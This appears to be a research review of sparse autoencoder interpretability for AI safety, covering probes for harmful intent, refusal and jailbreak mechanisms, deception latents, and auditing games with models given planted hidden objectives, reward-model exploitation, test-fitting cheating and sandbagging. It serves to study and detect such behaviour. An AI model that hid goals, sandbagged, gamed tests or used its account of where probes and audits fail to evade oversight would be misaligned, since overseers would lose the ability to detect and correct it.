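In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions. This changed the model's next-token probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. The result puzzled researchers because it suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the model needed.

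Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that comparing SAE errors with purely random directions was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a purely random direction doesn't reflect this pattern. Moving an activation in such a direction affects the model less than moving it in one along which activations normally vary. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the random direction. At layer 6, moving an activation this way did nearly as much damage as an SAE error of equal size. At other layers the match was looser, and they leave the reason open.

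Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried a similar correction earlier, but they used the direction y − x, from the original activation x to another activation y. Moving in that direction also subtracts part of x, which weakens everything the model had represented. In the later tests, directions containing −x did more damage on average than directions without it, so the earlier baseline was too damaging.

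The new baseline is good evidence that SAE errors are not abnormally harmful, at least at layer 6, but it doesn't change how much damage the reconstructions do. It also doesn't show that the errors contain no features. If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of features, and Lee and Heimersheim got almost the same results with real activations as with artificial ones. An error that does as much damage as such a mixture could easily be a mixture of features too.

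Other evidence also suggests that SAE reconstructions behave fairly normally. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), researchers moved an activation step by step towards a target and noted where the model's response changed fastest. This point came after about 41 steps on average for both real activations and SAE reconstructions, compared with about 52 for random targets. Reconstructions still differed slightly but systematically from real activations, which suggests that they lose some information.

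The size of an error also doesn't always match its effect on the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim note that SAEs that learn to preserve the model's final predictions, rather than copy the activation closely, generally have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. However, such an SAE may reach the same predictions by a different route through the model, which wouldn't help researchers find out what the original model does.

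### Errors that the dictionary creates

A TopK SAE can produce large errors even when the model is doing nothing unusual. For example, an SAE with one latent per coordinate that can use only one latent at a time reconstructs the activation (1.00, 0.99) as (1.00, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0.99). If an intervention nudges the activation to (0.99, 1.00), the SAE switches latents and reconstructs it as (0, 1.00), leaving an error of (0.99, 0). The activation has moved by about 0.014, but the reconstruction has moved by 1.41, a hundred times as far, and the error has moved almost as far in the opposite direction.

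In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models and found that such switches are common. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next SAE selected. The latents that entered or left accounted for most of the change in the SAE's description. Their combined effect on the reconstruction was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation, and the error cancelled the excess.

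Standard attribution graphs assume that the same latents stay selected after an intervention. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts every latent's new score and uses those scores to select latents again. For one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in predicted latent values from 74% to 12% of the true change.

Li then wrote each graph's predicted values back into the model to test how well they predicted the effect on verb agreement. Across 4,893 interventions, the standard graph's predictions were off by 0.146 on average and the margin graph's by 0.285. Predicting no change would have been off by 0.237. The margin graph described the latents more accurately but predicted behaviour worse because Li's test held the reconstruction error at its old value, so nothing cancelled the jumps. In the two-number example, combining the new reconstruction with the old error gives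 (0, 1.99), far from the true activation.

Some of an error node's causal effect therefore comes from undoing jumps that the SAE introduced. If the model fails when the error is removed, the cause may be an artefact of the SAE, a mechanism the SAE missed, or both. The size of the artefact depends on the type of SAE. In an SAE that keeps every positive score rather than a fixed number of scores, latents switching on or off changed the reconstruction by only 4.5% as much as the activation changed.

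Predictions of an intervention's effects should let the unexplained part of the activation change along with everything else. When Li predicted effects two layers ahead using only the middle layer's latents, the median prediction error was 88% of the true change for the standard graph and almost 100% for the margin graph. Following the whole activation through both layers reduced it to about 5%.

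### Predicting effects from known latents

Even with the error left in place, researchers can misjudge what the labelled latents do, because the effect of each latent alone may not reveal the effect of several together. For example, if either of two latents alone makes a model refuse but both together do not, adding up their separate effects wrongly predicts a refusal.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this matters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and kept or removed them in 384 random combinations, holding everything else fixed, including the reconstruction error. They used 256 combinations to estimate the latents' effects and the other 128 to test predictions based on those estimates. They did this for six simple behaviours in each of three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1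 8B.

Adding up individual effects predicted the ranking of the combinations very well, with an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking. This rose to 0.996 when Ma and colleagues included the effects of pairs. Steering was much less predictable. They added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B in various combinations and measured the model's response to 1,400 exam questions. Individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including pairs still left 39%. Interactions therefore seem to matter more when researchers add several steering directions to a model than when they remove latents that are already active.

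Across six SAEs trained at the same place in a smaller Gemma model, a prompt's unexplained variance barely predicted whether the summed effects would give the wrong direction of change, so low reconstruction error did not guarantee good predictions.

Choosing the wrong latents is another source of mistakes. Researchers often steer or ablate latents they find to be active when a behaviour occurs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that the paper's discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though it changed the activation much less.

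Guo and colleagues prove that observing a model on ordinary prompts is not enough, in general, to predict what an intervention will do. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is zero on every prompt anyone has tried. Those prompts can't distinguish a model that outputs the first number from one that outputs the first number plus five times the second. But if a researcher raises the second number to 1, the first model's output stays the same and the other's rises by 5.

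The remedy is to use the model's gradients, which measure how its output would respond to a small change in each number of the activation. In four models, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from linear probes were right in only 17% to 35%, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. Many of the probes' failures occurred because they read only the last token, while the latent was active on an earlier one. Gradients still predicted effects well when Guo and colleagues steered latents at up to their normal maximum strength, but the predictions failed for most latents at five times that strength.

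Both studies keep the error in place, so they concern the explained part of the model. They show that a team could correctly label a latent for a harmful behaviour and still be wrong about what happens when they remove it.

### Circuits made of neurons

One way to test whether SAEs cause some of the problem is to study neurons instead. The model computes neuron activations itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because neuron circuits seemed far too large. For example, Marks and colleagues needed about 50,000 neurons to explain half of Gemma-2-2B's performance on verb agreement.

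Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that much of the gap between neuron circuits and SAE circuits was due to which values researchers counted as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues used the values inside the block, before it combines them into that output, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed most of the remaining gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness on the verb task, and removing them almost eliminated the behaviour.

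This weakens the case that the damage from removing SAE errors reflects mechanisms that nobody can find. For at least one simple task, a small set of the model's own components performs the computation that SAEs could account for only with error nodes. The comparison is imperfect because the main results come from different models, though Arora and colleagues also report supporting results for Gemma 2. Verb agreement is also among the simplest language tasks, and their MLP circuits leave the attention heads running normally without explaining them.

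A method with no reconstruction error can also leave part of a model's computation unexplained. Arora and colleagues applied their method to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but steering the "state" group didn't change it. For most of 50 similar questions, a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, which also had high importance scores.

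## Tests on harmful intent, refusal and deception

It is harder to show that a tool misses something relevant to safety than something the model uses for grammar. To tell when a tool has missed a safety-relevant concept, researchers need a second way of detecting that concept. They have mostly studied harmful requests, refusals and lies, because people can supply labelled examples of each.

### Detecting harmful requests

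In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in user prompts. They read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They also counted successful jailbreaks as harmful, so the detector had to classify the request rather than predict the model's response.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, for instance by telling the model to play a "cocky genius". They also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking only how many words a harmful-looking text contained. This gave them 4,046 training prompts.

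The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. It used different jailbreaks and different innocent rewrites, one of which asked the model to repeat the text in capitals. A detector that learned only the quirks of the training prompts would do badly on this set.

Smith and colleagues evaluated each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

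| What the probe reads | Prompts like the training set | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| SAE reconstruction | About 0.002 lower | 0.039 to 0.048 lower |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the raw activation |
| Best single latent | Could not fit even the training prompts | Worse than the raw activation, though sometimes close |

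On the out-of-distribution set, the probe on the raw activation misranked about one pair in 1,000, while the probe on the reconstruction misranked about one in 20 to 25.

Smith and colleagues had expected probes on a few latents to do best on unfamiliar prompts, because such probes would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They also suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had never been trained on the model's own chat replies. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

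### Why the reconstruction did worse

The reconstruction result is the most direct evidence about the unexplained part of the activations. Both linear probes were trained on the same prompts, and the probe on the reconstruction had access to every latent. It lacked only the reconstruction error, so its worse results suggest that the error contained useful information about harmful intent.

An SAE can lose this information without causing a probe to make errors on familiar prompts. Suppose two numbers in the activation both rise on every harmful training prompt, but only the second rises when an unfamiliar jailbreak disguises the request. If the SAE drops the second number, a probe on the reconstruction still classifies every training prompt correctly but misses the disguised requests.

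This result doesn't prove that the SAE's reconstruction lost the information, which may remain in a form that the probe didn't learn to use from its training prompts. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts could test this. The result also doesn't show that the model uses whatever the SAE did lose. Finally, harmful intent is a property of the user's request, and a model might represent its own hidden goal quite differently.

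Smith and colleagues offered four explanations for the poor performance of probes on a few latents:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. It may also be a fuzzy concept that depends on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that linear probes generalise so well.
- It may be a simple combination of concepts that the SAE has learned badly.
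- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so a probe on a few latents has no reason to prefer the real ones.

They guessed that the truth was a mixture. The first and last explanations don't easily account for the reconstruction result, because that probe could use as many latents as it needed. The other two are failures of the SAE.

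Sam Marks, a lead author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected to using probes on a few latents to judge how completely an SAE describes activations. He expected that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a clear gap still implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Marks is right that the experiment also tests a separate idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, but his objection doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction.

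### Tests on 113 other datasets

A test of one concept in one model could be unrepresentative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. For example, one probing task was to identify front-page headlines, and another was to judge whether one sentence followed logically from another.

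They tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had five ordinary kinds of classifier. For each dataset, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data, first from those five and then with probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents added as candidates. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new data was slightly lower than without the SAE probes.

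Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes in four conditions that made learning difficult, where SAEs seemed more likely to help. They used as few as two training examples, made one class as rare as 5%, mislabeled up to half the examples, or tested the probes on data unlike the training data. SAE probes had no overall advantage in any condition.

In one test on unfamiliar data, a single latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. A latent for a dangerous topic could have the same weakness, and an auditor who tested it only in English would miss it.

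When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes combine latents from every token in a prompt but let ordinary probes read only the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In a separate summary, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

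These results agree with DeepMind's, but the two studies are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both used Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from the same family. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. Their study is therefore better evidence about how useful SAEs are for classification than about how much SAEs miss.

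### What a linear probe needs

The DeepMind study is also evidence against a safety gap, because an ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly. The information the SAE discarded was still in the activation, and a linear probe needs little compute to find it. Smith and colleagues expect that developers could already use such probes to monitor leading models for unsafe behaviour. They also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

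To test for harmful intent, somebody first had to think of it and collect thousands of labelled prompts. Nobody can do this for a kind of misbehaviour they haven't imagined. Even for a familiar concept such as deception, good examples may be hard to get, because the labeller has to know that the model represents one thing as true while stating another.

Marks describes a case in which labelled examples might not help at all. One model outputs the answer it represents as correct, while another outputs the answer it predicts people will consider correct. The two models may give the same answer to every question that people can reliably mark. A probe trained on those questions could learn to detect either mechanism with the same accuracy. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability comes from solving problems like this, and only about 35% from discovering problems that nobody anticipated.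 Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

SAEs can help find flaws in labelled data. In an early version of the DeepMind dataset, every harmful prompt was an instruction, while the harmless prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues noticed this because a latent for question marks separated the two groups very well. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probes too. Otherwise, a linear probe might have learned to detect question marks while appearing to detect harm.

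Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE by running a linear probe over a large body of text and looking at where it responded most strongly. Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this, and thought the probe method could fail if the accidental pattern was only the second or third most important thing the probe had learned.

### Latents labelled as deception

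An auditor could search an SAE's labels for words such as "deception" and watch those latents instead of training a probe. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this on models that were lying in a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden leader tries to get elected. Each model read an invented transcript of earlier rounds in which it was the hidden leader, then had to respond when other players asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

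The researchers examined SAE latents for a Gemma 2 model during these lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a latent for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 hand-picked latents up and down, but the model kept lying. Turning down latents for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

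An appendix reports some exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally stopped the model from lying, but made its text much less coherent. Turning up a latent labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. At least one label therefore helped identify a way to cause deception, though no labelled latent provided a clean way to prevent it.

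The design is too weak to support strong conclusions. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and the prompt told it to play "ruthlessly to win". Lying in such a game may be closer to acting than to deceiving a user. The study also did not compare each lie with the same statement made when it was true. With that comparison, DeLeeuw and colleagues could have looked for any latent that separated lies from honest answers, whatever its label.

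The labelled latents might also stay inactive because many of the passages that gave them their labels may be *about* deception, while a candidate who falsely claims to be a Liberal is lying without writing about deception. The experiment therefore suggests that searching by label is unreliable. It doesn't show that the dictionary has no latent for lying, or that the computation behind the lie was in the reconstruction error.

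DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the average activations of all the latents when the model made the illegal trade and when it refused. Plots of these activations showed two fairly distinct groups. But some of the latents that differed most represented securities regulation or trading code, so the groups may reflect the wording of the prompts. The researchers also didn't test a classifier on new prompts.

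### Labels that don't match what latents do

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found similar problems with labels for everyday topics. Using published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, they compared each latent's label with the words that activated the latent and with its effect when they used it to steer the model.

Some latents matched their labels. One labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. Another, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". It was active on "coffin", and when the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. A third latent, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup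 of poison".

A mismatch like this could make a safety intervention backfire. One latent had a label about exposure to hazards, but it also responded to exposure in photography. The unmodified model advised wearing protective glasses when asked about chemical experiments. When the researchers suppressed the latent, the model gave only general advice about handling chemicals. An engineer who suppressed the latent to make the model avoid dangerous subjects could therefore remove safety advice.

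Labels also failed to distinguish between latents. Five latents at one layer had labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, but the latents did not reliably respond most to the terms chosen for them. Another latent was labelled as being about climate change but was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues selected these examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples are not evidence of how often labels fail. Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of the reverse problem, a good latent with a wrong label. One latent identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching for Italy would have missed this latent, even though it was in the dictionary.

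### Finding latents that cause misaligned answers

Researchers can avoid relying on labels by starting from the behaviour and searching for latents that cause it. OpenAI's interpretability team has done this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving inaccurate health information, also begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

In their first method, the team compared the model before and after this extra training and chose the latents whose activity had changed most. They then steered the model with each of these latents and had another model grade its answers. Steering with every latent would have taken too much computing, because their SAEs typically have about two million. A latent's activity can change a lot without causing the bad behaviour, so the shortlist could omit the latents that matter most.

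Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed this by estimating each latent's effect on a particular answer before steering. The estimate for a latent with direction d at one token is

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is higher when the answer is less likely. The first factor, with its minus sign, is therefore how much moving along d favours the answer. The second is how far along d the activation is, compared with its average.

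For example, suppose latent A is 5 above its average activation but has no influence on the answer. Latent B is 1 above its average, and each unit step along its direction lowers the loss by 2. Attribution gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 2, so it selects B. Selecting by largest difference in activation would give A instead.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these scores over the prompt's tokens. They then compared each bad answer with an acceptable answer to the same prompt, which cancels much of what the two have in common. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences included more that could steer the behaviour, and had a larger average effect, than the 100 with the largest activation differences.

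The same latent ranked first in both cases. It was most active on heated political writing, and turning it up made the model aggressive and inflammatory. It also induced each problem more strongly than any other latent, increasing misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsements by 40%. A search for labels about health advice or flattery would probably have missed it, which is good evidence that starting from behaviour can find things that can't be found from labels.

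The attribution formula treats the gradient as roughly constant between a and ā, and it can be badly wrong when the gradient varies. It ranks only the directions in the dictionary, so it cannot identify a cause for which the SAE has no latent. Most importantly, researchers must already have seen the behaviour and collected examples of it, so the method is useful for explaining known misbehaviour but much less useful for showing that a model doesn't misbehave in other ways.

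### Refusal

Refusal is easier to study than deception because researchers can check whether a model has refused and whether an intervention makes it comply. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) looked for small sets of latents that control refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a refusal direction. At each layer, they shortlisted the 10 latents closest to that direction, then used attribution to choose the 20 most important overall. Reversing the sign of these latents' activity often made the models comply with harmful requests.

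The researchers repeated the search for seven kinds of harmful request. They classed latents that appeared for every kind as refusal latents, and those that appeared for only some kinds, such as violence or drugs, as harm latents. Suppressing the harm latents reduced activity in the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing much larger random sets of latents reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This is good evidence that the models represent harm and refusal separately, and that the harm representation helps to trigger the refusal one.

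Successful jailbreaks mostly affected the second step. Compared with plainly worded versions of the same requests, they reduced activity in the refusal latents by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. In Llama, activity in the harm latents fell by only 10%, so the model apparently still represented the request as harmful when it complied. A monitor on the harm latents could therefore catch a jailbreak that suppresses refusal.

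Yeo and colleagues also report that a probe on their refusal latents was more accurate on jailbreaks than a probe on the raw activation (0.85 against 0.52 in Gemma and 0.66 against 0.03 in Llama). The two studies count different answers as correct, so this result does not directly conflict with DeepMind's. DeepMind counts a successful jailbreak as harmful, while Yeo and colleagues count it as harmless because the model responds as if it were. Llama's raw-activation probe scored so low because it labelled 97% of these prompts harmful, which is what a detector of harmful requests should do.

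The refusal latents are therefore better at predicting whether the model will comply, while the raw activation is still a good source of information about the request. A safety team might want both. Relying on the refusal latents alone would be a mistake, because they are least active on the harmful requests that the model complies with.

The method is also likely to miss some relevant latents, as Yeo and colleagues acknowledge, because they kept only a few and considered only those close to the refusal direction. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched more widely and found that latents can matter even when they are inactive. Their search picked out 110 latents in Llama, of which 77 were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers left these 77 out of the ablation, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372, out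 of 861 prompts. This is probably because latents that were inactive at first compensated for the ablated ones, an effect called self-repair.

An auditor who inspected only the active latents would miss these backups. Many of the latents Prakash and colleagues found had labels about punctuation or programming, so searching the labels for "refusal" would also have missed them.

### Steering as a safety control

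Developers would like interventions to be localised, meaning that they change one unsafe behaviour and leave the rest of the model alone. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that whether changing a few latents is more localised than steering the whole activation depends heavily on how researchers compare the two.

Luo and colleagues removed refusal from several models, either by ablating SAE latents at one layer or by steering along a refusal direction. To compare the two fairly, they matched the total size of the change to the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, when they steered only at the SAE's layer, ablating latents produced a rate of coherent harmful answers up to 29 percentage points lower than steering did. Ablation had appeared to produce more harmful compliance than steering in an earlier comparison, but that comparison spread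 the steering over every layer, which left it weak at each one.

Ablating latents kept a large advantage over steering in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. However, for these two models, Luo and colleagues compared it only with steering across all layers, so the advantage could also shrink in a fairer test.

Strong interventions can also make a model write nonsense, which an automatic safety judge may label unsafe. When Luo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, a second judge did not confirm most of the apparent jailbreaks, and the model's reasoning had collapsed. Yeo and colleagues studied the same small model, which is a reason for caution about their results. But they used the type of judge that Luo and colleagues chose for their second check, and they altered about 20 latents rather than 50 to 3,200.

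Correcting a model's mistakes may be even harder. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short medical cases to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from safe cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

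The researchers then tried to use the model's internal information to make it detect the 79 hazards it had missed. Their best method took the difference between the average activations on detected and missed hazards, and added it to the model's activations at high strength. The model then detected 19 of the 79, but missed 4 of the 65 it had originally caught. Steering with SAE latents corrected none of the misses.

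The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and it used about 1,455 latents per token, far more than the 32 to 150 typical of a TopK SAE. Clamping random latents also changed none of the outcomes, so the intervention may have been too weak to test anything.

The gap between what the model represented and what it did may also be smaller than it looks. The AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while 45% is a detection rate at one cut-off, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The dataset could have raised the probe's AUROC, because a physician had invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 safe ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

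Even so, the experiment illustrates the difference between detecting a problem and fixing it. The probe learned from physicians' labels which activations indicate a hazard, but the model did not have to use that information when writing its answer. A hospital could still use an accurate probe to send doubtful cases to a doctor without correcting the model.

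## Audits of models with a deliberately planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour, and auditors try to find it. Unlike researchers who test for refusal or lying, the auditors don't know what they are looking for. Because the first team knows what it planted, it can count how often the auditors miss it, which nobody can do for an ordinary model. Some games also include harmless models so that the organisers can count false alarms.

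### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic planted this behaviour. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

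The auditors had to find the objective behind the model's odd behaviour involving chocolate, not just notice the behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

This apparent success for interpretability depended heavily on access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the successful interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the documents that caused it. Semantic search, which finds text by meaning rather than exact wording, was a good alternative. Marks, one of the game's authors, concluded that people can learn more from training data without interpretability than he had realised. He took this as evidence that fewer tasks need interpretability, not as a particular failing of SAEs.

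Anthropic later repeated the game with auditing agents, which are language models that independently question the target, use tools and write a report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed when the SAE's training data did not include the fictional study. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way of searching the training data. A real hidden goal might appear in very few documents, or emerge from many documents that never state it, and an SAE might then have no latent for it.

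Another Anthropic agent looks for worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to the company's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

### AuditBench

Testing an auditing tool on a single model can't show how well it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. These models rarely admit to the behaviour when asked. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

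The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
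| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Fixed opening words for the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| One of these three methods without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural. Internal tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped with only some models. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. When the models had the stronger training against confessing, agents with internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents without them.

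SAEs helped little overall but had one clear success. In one version of a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Latents for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the behavioural tools still did better, at 15 of 16 each. No internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behaviour by having the model write messages as the user, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

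Agents also overlooked evidence from their tools. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Someone measuring coverage by the latents an auditor has seen would count those latents as examined. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agents followed these leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

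These success rates measure how often an audit both reaches a mechanism and recognises it, so they can replace the product cd in the formula for a search that finds nothing. Suppose 10% of models have a harmful behaviour like those in AuditBench. If an audit with a 58% success rate finds nothing in a model, the probability that the model has such a behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 8%.

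This calculation assumes that auditors never raise a false alarm. AuditBench can't test that assumption, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

### False alarms in the sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an auditing game that penalised false alarms (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Auditors were asked to detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. They received five models: two that sandbagged on at least one test and three that were harmless.

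After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models. They were 95% confident that one of these was sandbagging, although it was a copy of a weaker model they already knew to be harmless, with extra layers that did nothing. The only model they said should be released was sandbagging. The scoring rules may have encouraged them to overstate their confidence, since a detection counted only at 90% or more.

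Taylor and colleagues conclude that internal evidence would have improved these predictions. Across many tests, linear probes for deception gave high scores to the sandbagging model that the auditors had cleared, and did so more consistently than for any other model. But the auditors didn't trust the probes, because harmless habits had triggered them in other models and nobody could be sure what they were detecting. On the other sandbagging model, the probes' scores were no higher when the model was underperforming than when it was doing its best.

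The researchers tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only after the game, when they knew the answers. Both sandbagging models had active latents for things like errors, hedging and refusal, which might have looked suspicious. But the most active latent in the original, unmodified Llama during the same tests was labelled as refusing an unethical request, even though the model refused nothing, so an auditor could easily have accused that model of sandbagging too.

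In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the sandbagging model they had missed, and their score rose to two out of five. The same method would have raised the other sandbagging model's result by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it underperformed, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. The method also raised a harmless model's result by 10 points on one test, so an improvement alone doesn't prove sandbagging.

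Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether a model has it. Developers could address this part of the safety gap without explaining any mechanism. However, models that sandbag to pursue their own goals may resist such training more than these models did.

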